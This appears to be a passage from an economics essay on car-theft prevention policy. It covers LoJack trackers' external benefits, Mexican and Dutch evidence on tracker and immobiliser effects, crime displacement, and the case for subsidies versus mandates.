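and the benefit of one more tracker is $1,408 · exp(−*L*/75). This equals the $97 cost when *L* is about 200, so a fifth of cars should have LoJack. At that point, another tracker is worth $92 a year to other people and $5 to its buyer. The right subsidy is therefore about $92 a year, or 95% of the price.

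A different curve would give a target other than one car in five. The 95% figure is more robust because it requires only that, as theft becomes rarer, the buyer's benefit and everyone else's shrink at the same rate.

On these numbers, a subsidy is much better than a mandate. Putting trackers in all cars would cost $97 per car every year. Theft cost only about $100 per car before anyone had LoJack, so a mandate would cost nearly as much as it could save. Hidden trackers in a minority of cars can protect a whole city, so there's no need to pay for them in the rest.

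Insurers did offer discounts on LoJack cars, but according to NBER these were well below the level needed. This is a little puzzling. An insurer that covers a tenth of a city's cars should save about $133 a year in claims from thefts that one more tracker prevents, and up to $75 on the car that carries it. It would gain by giving trackers away. One likely reason it doesn't is that its rivals' claims fall too, and competition then pushes everyone's premiums down. The savings end up with drivers, while the insurer that bought the trackers is left with the bill. (Insurers may also have doubted that the effect was so large.)

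Ayres (2007), in *freakonomics of car theft*, argued for much bigger discounts and gave a second reason for them. He had spent a night in a New Haven police car that tracked a stolen car with LoJack to the home of the owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, didn't know about the transmitter, and had arranged the theft to collect the insurance. Ayres concluded that people who know they have LoJack are less likely to steal their own cars, so buying it also shows an insurer that the owner is honest.

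If so, it isn't quite true that LoJack leaves the buyer's own theft rate unchanged, and some of the measured fall in theft could be a fall in fraud. But fraud can't explain much of the fall, because with LoJack in 2% of cars, theft would fall by only about 2% even if nobody ever stole, or faked the theft of, a car that had it.

### How 2% of cars could matter so much

In a year, a car with LoJack had a 2.5% chance of being stolen and prevented, on average, a third of a theft. Any explanation of the result therefore has to account for about 13 thefts prevented for every LoJack car stolen.

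Arrests alone don't seem to explain the fall in theft. The arrest rate was three times as high for LoJack cars as for others. But if only 2% of cars have LoJack, a thief who picks a car at random faces an average risk of arrest just 4% higher than before. He would have to be remarkably sensitive to that risk for theft to fall by 17%.

Smaller hauls explain even less. If LoJack worked only by reducing what thieves earn per car, a social benefit of $1,333 and a private benefit of $75 would require an elasticity *η* of about 18. It is hard to believe that thieves would commit 18% fewer thefts because the average car had become 1% less profitable.

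The better explanation involves chop shops, the garages that take stolen cars apart and sell the pieces. According to *LoJack Corporation*, a company history, people in the business said it took 40 seconds to steal a car and 40 minutes to cut it up. A 1984 compact that cost $8,885 new yielded $32,548 in parts. If the transmitter is still working when the car reaches the garage, it leads the police to the garage as well as to the thief.

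A chop shop also handles far more cars than one thief takes in a night. If a share *q* of cars have LoJack and the garage takes in *n* cars chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The Notre Dame slides work this out for a share of 3%. A garage that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of getting a LoJack car, and one that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. At 2%, the chances are 64% and 87%. So a risk that a teenager out for a joyride could reasonably ignore is one that a garage owner can expect to meet within a year or two. (The same arithmetic would give less comfort to an AI company that hid a mark in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief may need to steal those only once.)

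In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops. Suppose that police traced one in four stolen LoJack cars to a chop shop that handled 50 cars a year, and that closing the shop prevented a year's worth of thefts. That comes to about 12 thefts prevented per stolen LoJack car, close to the 13 that need explaining. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no other shop takes over the business.

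Thieves may also have overestimated how many cars had LoJack. A thief who heard of arrests but couldn't check any particular car might easily guess 10% when the truth was 2%. This would make the device more effective for a while, but the effect could fade as thieves gained experience. LoJack also doesn't deter every thief. A prosecutor who commented on Ayres's post had recently dealt with a man who took a car he knew had LoJack.

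Vásquez offers a formal account of the benefit to people without LoJack. In his model, owners differ in how much trouble and expense it takes them to guard a car. Thieves can't see what any one owner has done, so each decides whether to steal by the average chance that an attempt will fail. When a tracker comes on the market at a fixed price, the owners who find other precautions most costly buy it. The average chance of failure rises and some thieves give up. If the rate of attempted theft falls from *α*₁ to *α*₂, the owners who didn't buy gain

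∫ (1 − *D*(*α*)) *M* d*α*, taken from *α*₂ to *α*₁,

where *M* is the loss from a theft and *D* is the average chance that an attempt fails, with tracked cars treated as perfectly safe. *D* depends on *α* because owners guard their cars less carefully when fewer thieves are about. What they save in this way is part of the benefit, and a count of thefts alone would miss it.

The model explains why non-buyers gain, but it does little to explain how much they gain. It assumes that each criminal attempts only one theft, so it leaves out chop shops. In the model, if 2% of cars have LoJack, the average chance that a theft fails can rise by at most two percentage points.

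Vásquez also uses LoJack to illustrate his claim that tougher penalties can increase crime when victims spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose. A car owner with LoJack spent $97 a year and expected to lose $25, which is 2.5% of $1,000. But the model's condition applies to the average car owner, and at least 98% of car owners had no LoJack and expected to lose $100 each. The example therefore gives no reason to think that tougher penalties would have increased crime in these cities.

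### How wrong the estimate could be

The most worrying source of bias is a change in police effort. LoJack supplied its equipment to special auto-theft task forces as well as to ordinary departments. A city may sign up for LoJack because its police have decided to do more about car theft, and that extra effort alone could reduce theft. The check on other crimes would not reveal this bias, since a car-theft squad has little effect on burglary.

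Other improvements in security pose a similar problem. Cook and MacDonald, in *Public Safety Through Private Action*, point to increasingly sophisticated alarms, locks and monitoring equipment as a neglected factor in the fall in American crime in the 1990s. If car alarms spread faster in LoJack cities than elsewhere, which is plausible where theft was high, some of their effect on theft would be wrongly attributed to LoJack.

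LoJack would still be worth its cost even if the estimate were far too high. If the true effect were a fifth of what Ayres and Levitt found, so that it took 15 trackers to prevent one theft a year, the benefit to other people would be $267 a year, and the total would still be about three and a half times the cost. If the buyer's own $75 counts in full, the benefits exceed the cost as long as 180 trackers prevent at least one theft a year. If it counts for nothing, the threshold is 41 trackers. The evidence therefore supports some subsidy much more strongly than it supports any particular figure, such as 15 to one.

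The figure is harder to apply to the present. Thieves stole more than 1.4 million vehicles in the United States in 1997. By 2015 the number had fallen to 707,758, with an average loss of $7,001, according to FBI figures in LoJack's *Comparing Data from FBI and NICB Reports* (2016). Cars without a tracker had also become less likely to be recovered. LoJack's *Newly Released FBI Auto Theft Data Reveals Alarming Trends* (2012) put the national recovery rate in 2011 at 52%, the lowest in 30 years, and the rate for LoJack cars at over 90%.

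If the risk to each car halves and nothing else changes, a tracker is worth half as much, or about seven times its cost. But many new cars now leave the factory with a data connection that can report their location, so thieves already have reason to expect a tracker, and one more hidden transmitter should deter them less than it did in 1990. The effect also depends on how much car theft still supplies chop shops, because a joyrider who abandons the car by morning doesn't lead the police to anyone else. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on American data from after 1994, so 15 to one is best read as an estimate for big cities with a lot of professional car theft and almost no trackers.

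## LoJack in Mexican Fords, where thieves could tell

Thieves in Mexico could work out which cars had a LoJack tracker, even though it was hidden, as in the United States. Ford fitted LoJack to every new car of certain models in certain states and advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used this programme to estimate how LoJack affects car theft when it is an observable precaution.

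### The Ford programme

The Mexican company that held the rights to LoJack faced high set-up costs and didn't know how many drivers would buy it, so it made Ford its only customer for a fixed period. Ford paid for the tracker and a year of service, after which owners could renew for about $100 a year. The programme began in 2001 with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco. It expanded to three states in and around Mexico City in 2002 and covered nine models by 2003.

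The cars had no decals, but Ford's dealers publicized the programme in the local media. A thief looking at a new Ford Explorer in Mexico City in 2003 could therefore be fairly sure that it had a tracker and that the Nissan next to it didn't.

Ford executives told Gonzalez-Navarro that they wanted to sell more cars, not to reduce theft. Before the programme, theft was not rising faster for the chosen models than for others. Ford also charged the same price across the country, which gave buyers no reason to shop in another state. These facts make it easier to attribute later changes in theft to LoJack.

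An earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, sets out the thief's choice. He steals a car for a chop shop if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *JP* ≥ *C*,

where *B* is what the shop pays him, *P* is the chance that he is caught before he delivers the car, *J* is what jail would cost him and *C* is the cost of finding and taking the car. Suppose that *B* is $1,500 and *J* is $10,000. If LoJack raises *P* from 5% to 15%, the left-hand side falls from $925 to −$225, and he leaves Explorers alone. The Nissan is worth as much to him as before. But chop shops still have customers for Explorer parts, so they may offer more for Explorers from states without LoJack. Owners there would then face more theft because of trackers in someone else's state.

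### What happened to theft

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) matched sales figures to data on every car theft reported to Mexico's insurance association from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model and model year. The study divides the cars into four groups and estimates how much theft in each group deviated from its earlier trend after LoJack was introduced in the state or, for states without LoJack, in the nearest state that got it.

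| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped models, LoJack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) | −123 to −115 |
| Other models, LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | −761 to +165 |
| Same models as equipped, other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 (+5%) | −54 to +138 |

Insurers record a theft even if the police find the car the next day, so the 48% fall reflects fewer thefts, not just more recoveries. The range around it is probably too narrow because only four states had the programme. Other versions of the calculation in the article give falls of 41% to 43%.

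The 22 extra thefts in other states amount to 18% of the 119 prevented. They were concentrated in the nearest third of those states, within about 320 kilometers, where thefts of the LoJack models rose by 156%. This pattern fits thieves supplying a market for parts better than thieves looking for any large car. If thieves had switched to other cars, thefts of similar models in the same city should have risen. But in the article's online appendix, Gonzalez-Navarro finds that models in the same class as a LoJack model did slightly better than models in other classes.

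### Why the estimate of displacement fell

The 2008 working paper was much more pessimistic. It estimated that thefts of equipped cars fell by 55%, or 152 a year, but found about 90 more thefts a year in bordering states and 69 more in the next ring of states. Almost every prevented theft had apparently moved elsewhere, so Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that the programme was a net loss for society.

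Most of those extra thefts were of models that never came with LoJack. The working paper estimated that the bordering states had about 83 extra thefts of these models and 22 of the LoJack models. The 2013 article no longer finds a clear rise for the other models, which is the main reason the displacement estimate fell from nearly 100% to 18%.

Compared with the working paper, the article moves three models that got LoJack only in late 2004 or 2005 into the group without it, ends its data eight months earlier and leaves out cars more than three years old. It also estimates all four groups together and lets each state's trend in theft follow a curve instead of a straight line. The last change seems to matter. When Gonzalez-Navarro uses straight-line trends in the article, theft of other models in states without LoJack rises by about 12%, which is borderline statistically significant. With curved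 trends, the rise is 5% and could easily be chance. If theft in those states was already accelerating, using a straight line would wrongly count the acceleration as an effect of LoJack. The rise in theft of the LoJack models themselves appears whether the trends are straight, curved or left out.

The published figures are therefore the ones to use, but 18% is only the displacement that the study could detect, and there may have been more. If all 119 prevented thefts had moved to other models in the same four states, theft of those models would have risen by only 3%, well within the margin of error. The best estimate for those models is a fall of 298 thefts, which would mean that LoJack helped other owners a great deal. The data can't show which of these happened.

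### More than a hundred trackers per theft

Preventing one theft a year took far more trackers in Mexico than in the American cities, where it took three. Insurers recorded about nine thefts a year per 1,000 cars in the Mexican states with LoJack. A 48% fall prevents 4.3 of these, so it took about 230 trackers to prevent one recorded theft a year, or about 115 if insurers heard about only half of all thefts.

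At $100 a year per tracker, the lower Mexican figure comes to $11,500 per prevented theft, compared with about $300 in the United States. That may be less than a new Explorer was worth, and owners also gained from recoveries, because LoJack's recovery rate was far above the 48% for stolen cars in Mexico generally. So the programme was a very expensive way to prevent theft, but not clearly a loss for the victims.

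The Mexican and American cases also differ in coverage. Ford put trackers in all the cars of a model, while in American cities no more than 2% of cars had one, and the first few trackers probably account for most of the reduction in theft. Theft rates after owners stopped paying support this. About 60% renewed after the first year, and the working paper reports that only 40% still had the service after the second. Thieves couldn't tell who had renewed, so within these models LoJack gradually became a hidden precaution. Theft was 51% lower in a car's first year on the road and 44% lower in its second. Thieves may not have known that service had lapsed, but if they did, many of the trackers were unnecessary. The working paper suggests that it would be better for governments to give trackers to a random share of owners than to put one in every car, as Mexico City officials were trying to do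 in 2008.

Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 to save money. The models with LoJack had not gained market share, perhaps because an insured owner saves little when theft becomes rarer. The LoJack company then began selling to anyone who wanted a tracker, as it did in the United States.

### What a measure of displacement can miss

Displacement is the share of prevented thefts that happen instead to other targets, at other places or times, or by other methods. To calculate it, a researcher has to estimate how many of the protected cars and how many of the unprotected cars would have been stolen if no car had been protected. Neither number can be observed.

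The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a protected group with the change in an unprotected one. This comparison is misleading when protection displaces thefts from the first group to the second. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts a year. One hires guards, and 20 of its thefts move to the other, leaving 80 in the first and 120 in the second. The gap between them is now 40, so the guards appear to have prevented 40 thefts when they prevented none. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group mainly with its own past. But with that approach, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of LoJack.

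Researchers disagree about a well-known study in Buenos Aires because of this problem. In July 1994, a bomb destroyed the city's main Jewish centre and killed 85 people. A week later, the government ordered round-the-clock police protection for Jewish and Muslim institutions, which put officers on particular blocks for reasons unrelated to car theft. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared car thefts across 876 blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded institution. Theft on guarded blocks fell by 0.081 cars a month, or 75%, relative to blocks more than two blocks away. Theft one or two blocks away did not change significantly.

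The government also banned parking in front of some institutions, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky measured the lost space and found that it could explain only about 0.012 of the 0.081. They acknowledged that thefts might have moved in ways they couldn't measure. (Even without displacement, guarding a block cost about $3,400 a month and prevented about $680 worth of car theft, though of course the officers were there to stop bombs.)

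In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy re-examined the same data. They divided the unguarded blocks into near ones, up to three blocks from an institution, and far ones, and compared only blocks in the same neighborhood with identical theft records before the attack. This left 21 guarded blocks, 218 near ones and 68 far ones. Theft on guarded blocks was no longer distinguishable from theft on far blocks, while near blocks each had 0.061 more thefts a month. On this evidence, the fall in theft that the original study reported on guarded blocks may actually have been a rise on nearby ones.

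But thieves moving round the corner can't explain the whole rise. An extra 0.061 thefts on each of 218 blocks is about 13 a month, while Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimate that thefts on all 37 guarded blocks together fell by only three a month. Even the bottom of the range that Donohue and colleagues give for the near blocks implies more than four extra thefts a month. Something else must also have raised thefts there. Drivers may have parked on nearby streets because of the ban or for fear of another bomb, or those streets may have lost some of their usual patrols. Donohue and colleagues mention these possibilities and use "displacement" loosely to cover them.

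The lack of a fall in theft on guarded blocks is also weaker evidence against guards than it seems. Fifteen of the 21 blocks had no recorded theft in the months before the attack, so officers had little to prevent. In Belgrano, the neighborhood with the most theft, the estimated fall was 0.087, close to the original figure, but it was based on only four guarded blocks and could have been due to chance. Donohue and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Their study is better evidence that the original comparison was unreliable than that guards don't deter thieves.

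### What reviews find on average

Reviews of many studies suggest that displacement is usually partial. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) covered 102 evaluations, with over 570 checks for displacement because several evaluations checked in more than one way. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26% of these checks found displacement and 27% found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure had not targeted. For crime moving to other targets, which matters most for a car with a visible lock, the figures were 33% and 24%.

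The 26% measures how often displacement turned up, not the share of prevented crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether it contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. The figure therefore can't be compared with Gonzalez-Navarro's 18%, which measures the size of displacement. The review did find that displacement tended to be smaller than the direct reduction in crime, but that finding comes from only 13 of the studies. Eck's older review of 33 studies found little or no displacement in 30 of them.

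These averages may understate displacement. An evaluation that finds no displacement may, like the Mexican study, be unable to detect a small rise in a large number of thefts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may move to places that supply no data, or to crimes such as shoplifting that victims seldom report. In Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro could check for a shift to other crimes only through convictions. Convictions for theft rose by about 10% in the LoJack states. This could mean that the police caught more car thieves or that thieves turned to stealing other things, or it could mean nothing.

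The center's account of when to expect displacement is more useful to a lawmaker than the average. Displacement is more likely if offenders steal for a living and know of similar, unprotected targets. Someone who stole a car because it was easy may not bother to look for another. A trade in stolen Explorers is close to the worst case, so it is mildly encouraging that the study detected only 18% displacement there.

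### Moving theft to people who lose less

*"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (Mikos, 2006) disputes the assumption made so far that a precaution is completely wasted if it only displaces a theft. Some people, whom Mikos calls eggshell victims, lose more than others from the same crime, for instance because the stolen item has sentimental value or would be hard for them to replace. They have more reason to buy protection, so displaced crime should tend to fall on people who lose less.

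In Mikos's example, burglars break into ten of a hundred houses each year. Ten of the residents would each lose $30,000 if burgled, and the other ninety would each lose $10,000. A $1,500 alarm with a sign outside sends burglars elsewhere. The ten residents with more to lose each expect to lose $3,000 a year without an alarm, so they buy one. The other ninety each expect to lose only $1,000, or $1,111 once the ten have alarms, so they don't. There are still ten burglaries, but their expected cost falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The alarms cost $15,000, which leaves a gain of $5,000.

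Whether the alarms benefit society overall depends on their price. If *p* is the risk of burglary, *H* the loss to an eggshell victim and *L* the loss to a neighbor, the eggshell victim will pay up to *pH*, or $3,000, for an alarm. But her alarm saves society only about *p*(*H* − *L*), or $2,000, because a neighbor suffers the burglary instead. If alarms cost $2,500, the ten would still buy them and would spend $25,000 to save society $20,000. Mikos is right that displacement need not be pure waste, but also accepts that owners may still buy too much visible protection. In this example, they will if the price is between $2,000 and $3,000.

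It also matters who gains and who loses. If an alarm costs $1,500, the ten buyers gain $15,000 in total after paying for their alarms, and the other ninety lose $10,000 in total. Nobody compensates the ninety, who did nothing to cause the extra burglaries.

The argument works best if the people whom theft would harm most spend the most on protection, but spending may depend on wealth instead. Mikos expects this problem to be limited, since poor households have less to steal and can afford a cheap steering-wheel lock. The evidence is not very reassuring. In a Washington, D.C., survey that Mikos cites, richer households were more likely to add locks and poorer ones to stay home at night. Poorer households also suffered about twice as many burglaries as rich ones in the American survey that Baumann and Friehe cite, although displacement may not be the reason.

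Counting harm in dollars misses differences in hardship. In another of Mikos's examples, twenty households, each with $10,000 worth of property, protect themselves, and a burglar turns to households with $5,000 worth. Mikos counts each displaced burglary as a saving of $5,000. But if the first household earns $200,000 a year and the second earns $40,000, the loss rises from 5% of a year's income to 12.5%, so the hardship has probably grown even though the dollar loss has halved.

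Mexico offers little evidence of beneficial displacement. Ford chose which cars got LoJack by model and state, not by how much their owners had to lose. The displaced thefts fell on owners of the same models in nearby states, and there is no reason to think they lost less. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint, so some of these owners may have suffered much more than the loss of a car. A year later, owners of equipped Fords decided whether to pay to renew, and those with the most to lose may well have been the ones who did. But thieves couldn't tell who had renewed, so renewals couldn't steer them towards other owners.

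Mikos is wary of subsidies and mandates for precautions that only move crime, because they protect people who may have no special need of it. A ban would go too far, because it would stop eggshell victims from protecting themselves. Mikos prefers a tax based on what the next victim stands to lose, though this is hard to calculate. A state would also have little reason to levy the tax if the next victim lives in another state. This is partly why Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that states coordinate their efforts against car theft or leave them to a higher level of government.

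## Engine immobilisers made compulsory in Europe

An engine immobiliser stops a thief from driving a car away, whereas LoJack helps the police find the car after it has been stolen. A chip in the key sends a coded radio signal to a receiver near the ignition lock. Without the right code, the ignition or the fuel pump won't work, so a thief can't start the car by joining wires under the dashboard. The driver doesn't have to switch anything on, and most drivers don't know the device is there.

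The European Union (1995) made immobilisers compulsory in new types of car from January 1997 and in all new cars from October 1998. Carmakers began fitting them before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

### What happens while old cars remain

An owner who buys an immobiliser privately may only divert the thief to another car. A mandate removes part of this problem, because a thief who gives up on one new car gains nothing by trying another. But he can still turn to old cars, which are easy to recognize. Although an immobiliser isn't visible from the street, a Dutch number plate shows a car's age, and anyone could tell a Peugeot 205, which never had an immobiliser as standard, from the 206 that replaced it in 1998.

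In a simple model, each thief tries cars at random, can't start one with an immobiliser, and gives up after three failures. The share of cars with immobilisers, *q*, rises as new cars replace old ones. A thief fails three times with probability *q*³, so thefts fall to 1 − *q*³ of their original level. If thieves gave up after one failure, thefts would fall to 1 − *q*. The difference, *q* − *q*³, is the share of the original thefts displaced to other cars.

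| Cars with an immobiliser | Thefts (originally 100) | Of which displaced | Risk to a car without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98 | 23 | 1.3 times the original |
| 50% | 88 | 38 | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 58 | 33 | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 27 | 17 | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | – |

Fitting immobilisers to the first quarter of cars accounts for a quarter of the cost but prevents almost no thefts. More than half of the total fall in thefts comes from fitting them to the last quarter. Displacement of theft onto unprotected cars is worst when a little over half of cars have an immobiliser, and the last people to drive old cars without one face nearly three times their original risk of theft.

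LoJack could hurt thieves even when few cars had it, because a single tracker could lead the police to a chop shop that handled many other cars. An immobiliser wastes only a minute of a thief's time, so it does him little harm until protected cars are hard to avoid.

### The Dutch evidence

The best estimates come from van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, who had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and studied 24 common models. They couldn't simply compare cars with and without immobilisers, because the protected cars were newer and the risk of theft changes with age. But carmakers made the device standard at different times. The Volkswagen Golf had it from 1995, for example, and the Ford Escort only from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard could therefore separate the effect of the immobiliser from the effects of a car's model, age and year of manufacture,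 and from changes in theft across the country. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(*y*) = *β* · *IMMO* + *γ* · *OLD* + effects of model, age, year of manufacture and calendar year,

where *y* is the theft rate, *IMMO* is the share of cars with a standard immobiliser, and *OLD* marks cars without one after protected cars of the same model have come on the market.

When van Ours and Vollaard leave out *OLD*, *β* is −0.72. When they include it, *β* is −0.46 and *γ* is 0.26. They interpret these estimates as a 72% lower risk for protected cars, a 26% higher risk for older ones and a net fall in theft of 46%, or about half. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), puts the net fall at 40%.

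The working paper's equation uses logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.46 means a fall of 37%, and one of 0.26 means a rise of 30%. The 37% compares the theft rate of protected cars with that of unprotected cars before the change, so it estimates how far theft should fall once every car has an immobiliser, not how far it had fallen on average over the period. On average, only 43% of the cars in the sample had one, so a 37% fall for those cars and a 30% rise for the rest would roughly cancel out.

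That is probably too gloomy. The estimate of displacement is imprecise, and the true rise in thefts of old cars could be anywhere from zero to about 70%. The method also removes any change that affected all cars equally, so it would not detect thieves who gave up stealing cars altogether. It could also miss displacement between models. Still, the simple model predicts heavy displacement at this stage.

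The device itself cost no more than €50 a car. Before the change, thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasted about 14.5 years. With a 46% fall in theft, preventing one theft takes 30 immobilisers, which cost €1,500. The 2016 article gives 34, or €1,700. Van Ours and Vollaard compare the cost with an estimate of €6,600 for the harm done by an average vehicle theft, and cite other estimates ranging from €5,000 to €12,000.

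An immobiliser's €50 cost comes at the start, while its benefits arrive over the life of the car. Discounting those benefits at 5% a year raises the cost per theft prevented from €1,700 to about €2,400. The mandate's benefits still easily exceed its costs, and it would break even if preventing a theft took 132 immobilisers instead of 34.

An immobiliser seems to have prevented about as many thefts per car in small, cheap cars as in executive cars, which would weaken the objection that a mandate puts the same device in every car, whatever the risk. The device worked best on small, cheap cars, where theft fell by about half, compared with about 15% for executive cars, although the latter figure could easily be due to chance. But thieves stole new executive cars about four times as often as new city cars.

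### Seven countries

In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for Britain's Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) looked for the effect of immobilisers on national crime figures. They estimated when half of all vehicles in each of seven countries had an immobiliser, then compared the figures for the five years before that date with those for the five years after.

| Country | Half of vehicles had one | Vehicle theft, five years before | Vehicle theft, five years after | Burglary, five years after |
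|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

Vehicle theft followed no common pattern before the halfway point and fell by roughly 40% everywhere after it. The simple model fits this pattern quite well. Using the Home Office's estimates of how many British vehicles had immobilisers, it predicts that theft would fall by 14% from 1995 to 2000 and by 55% over the next five years.

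Immobilisers should have little effect on burglary, so burglary is a useful check. In Scotland and Australia, burglary fell almost as much as vehicle theft, so something else may have reduced both. The Dutch and American figures are more persuasive, although the American date is uncertain. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser even in 2010.

British records also show the displacement. In 1997, thieves took about 2% of the cars registered in 1990. By 2003 they were taking more than 3% of those still on the road, although overall car theft had fallen.

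But immobilisers can't easily explain why theft in England and Wales began to fall in 1993, when only about 5% of vehicles had one. Between 1996 and 1997, the theft rate fell by 17% for cars made in the 1990s and by 16% for older cars, nearly all of which lacked an immobiliser. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the total fall to immobilisers.

### Did immobilisers cause the whole fall?

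Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, concludes that immobilisers caused all of the 80% fall in the American car theft rate between 1990 and 2020.

The main evidence comes from General Motors, which made eight of the ten most stolen new models of 1985. In 1986 it began fitting immobilisers to the cars most at risk of theft. Among models that received the device, the average theft rate fell from 9.5 per 1,000 new cars in 1983 to 1988 to 2.1 in 1992 to 1995. Among similar models without it, the rate hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.3.

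This is strong evidence that the device protected the cars that had it, but weaker evidence about car theft in general. The steady theft rate for similar models is weak evidence against displacement, but theft of Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford protected their cars, and Farrell thinks displacement was partly responsible. The figures also cover only cars stolen in the year they were made. Those thefts averaged about 36,000 a year from 1983 to 2014, while well over a million vehicles of all ages were stolen in the United States in 1997.

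Farrell also argues that the European studies underestimate the effect. The Home Office assumed that hardly any cars had immobilisers before 1992, but carmakers had already started to fit them to the models thieves liked best, where each device prevents the most theft. The Dutch study left out luxury and sports cars and measured displacement when it was near its peak. These criticisms are fair, but they don't explain why theft of old British cars fell as fast as theft of newer ones in 1997, so it seems safer to credit immobilisers with much of the long decline than with all of it.

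### A subsidy instead

Each extra immobiliser brings more benefit than the last, unlike LoJack trackers, whose diminishing benefit made a subsidy more suitable than a mandate. In the simple model, an immobiliser installed when three quarters of cars already have one prevents 1.7 times as many thefts as the average immobiliser. A subsidy that persuades half of owners would therefore end the spread of immobilisers at about the worst point.

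In 1997 Western Australia began to pay part of the cost of adding immobilisers to existing cars. Potter and Thomas (2001), in *Engine Immobilisers*, thought the scheme reasonably successful, while Morgan and colleagues stress that many owners didn't take it up. In 1999 the state made immobilisers compulsory in new cars and in any car less than 25 years old that changed hands. The rest of Australia required them only in new cars, and only from July 2001.

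By 2008, thieves in Western Australia stole more cars under five years old than cars in any other age group, while nationally they still preferred cars aged 15 to 19. Vehicle theft in Western Australia had fallen 64% from its peak by 2009, but nationally it took until 2013 to fall 62%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because theft in the state may have started to fall in 1995, before the subsidy.

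Morgan and colleagues think Europe would have done better to cover all vehicles at once. They point to West Germany, which required steering locks on every car in 1961 and where thefts fell by 20% in three years. But they don't work out what covering all vehicles would have cost. A ten-year-old Dutch car had about four and a half years left, so on the 2016 figures, fitting immobilisers to about 110 such cars would prevent one theft. That would justify spending €60 on each, or perhaps €100 once three quarters of cars had the device. Fitting one to an old car would probably cost more than the €50 it costs in a factory, so the case for including old cars depends on cheap installation or a high risk of theft.

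### Thieves' answers to the immobiliser

A uniform rule gives every thief the same obstacle to overcome. At first they mostly got around it by stealing keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms, or by lifting the car onto a truck. This may have made some of the remaining thefts worse, because a thief who wants the key may break into a house or rob the driver. CarSafe, an Australian body that works to reduce car theft, says more than 70% of car thefts in Australia now start with the thief getting the keys.

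About ten years after immobilisers appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. By 2016, anyone could buy the equipment online. Morgan and colleagues found little sign that many thieves were using it, perhaps because it appealed only to those who planned ahead. But they worried that other thieves just hadn't heard about it yet.

The European rule would have been worthwhile even if every immobiliser had stopped working after five years, because preventing a theft would then have cost about €4,900, less than the €6,600 of harm. But a mandate that requires one fixed design will lose its value sooner than one that keeps raising the standard. General Motors replaced its first system after thieves found its weaknesses, and British insurers' standards went through six generations between 1993 and 2014. The immobiliser's initial quality also matters.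 In Australia, according to Insurance News' *Car thieves immobilised*, cars with an approved immobiliser were less than a third as likely to be stolen as cars without one, while other immobilisers at best halved the risk.

### Leaving it to owners and carmakers

An immobiliser that costs €50 and prevents one theft for every 34 cars is worth about €194 to an owner who bears the whole loss. Such an owner should buy one without prompting. Yet in a 2005 survey, almost 90% of Dutch car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car.

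Van Ours and Vollaard conclude that people are bad at guarding against rare losses. They found little sign that immobilisers protected other people's cars, so the usual argument about external benefits doesn't support this mandate. If anything, an owner who buys an immobiliser harms other owners, because thieves target their cars instead. Insurance could also explain why owners don't guard against theft, even if they judge the risk perfectly, because an owner whose insurer pays for the stolen car saves much less than €194.

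The United States encouraged immobilisers without requiring them. A 1984 law required carmakers to stamp identifying numbers on 14 parts of their most stolen models unless they installed an equally effective anti-theft device. This led carmakers to fit immobilisers to the models most at risk, but gave them much less reason to protect the others. The Home Office estimated that the share of vehicles with an immobiliser reached half six years later in the United States than in Europe. In 2009, about one in seven new American vehicles still came without one, including some sold by Hyundai and Kia.

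## Hyundai and Kia cars sold in America without immobilisers

Hyundai and Kia went on selling cars without immobilisers in the United States long after nearly all other makes had adopted the device. These are the shares of models that had one as standard:

| Model year | Hyundai and Kia | Other makes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17% | 92% |
| 2015 | 26% | 96% |
| 2022 | 84% | 96% |

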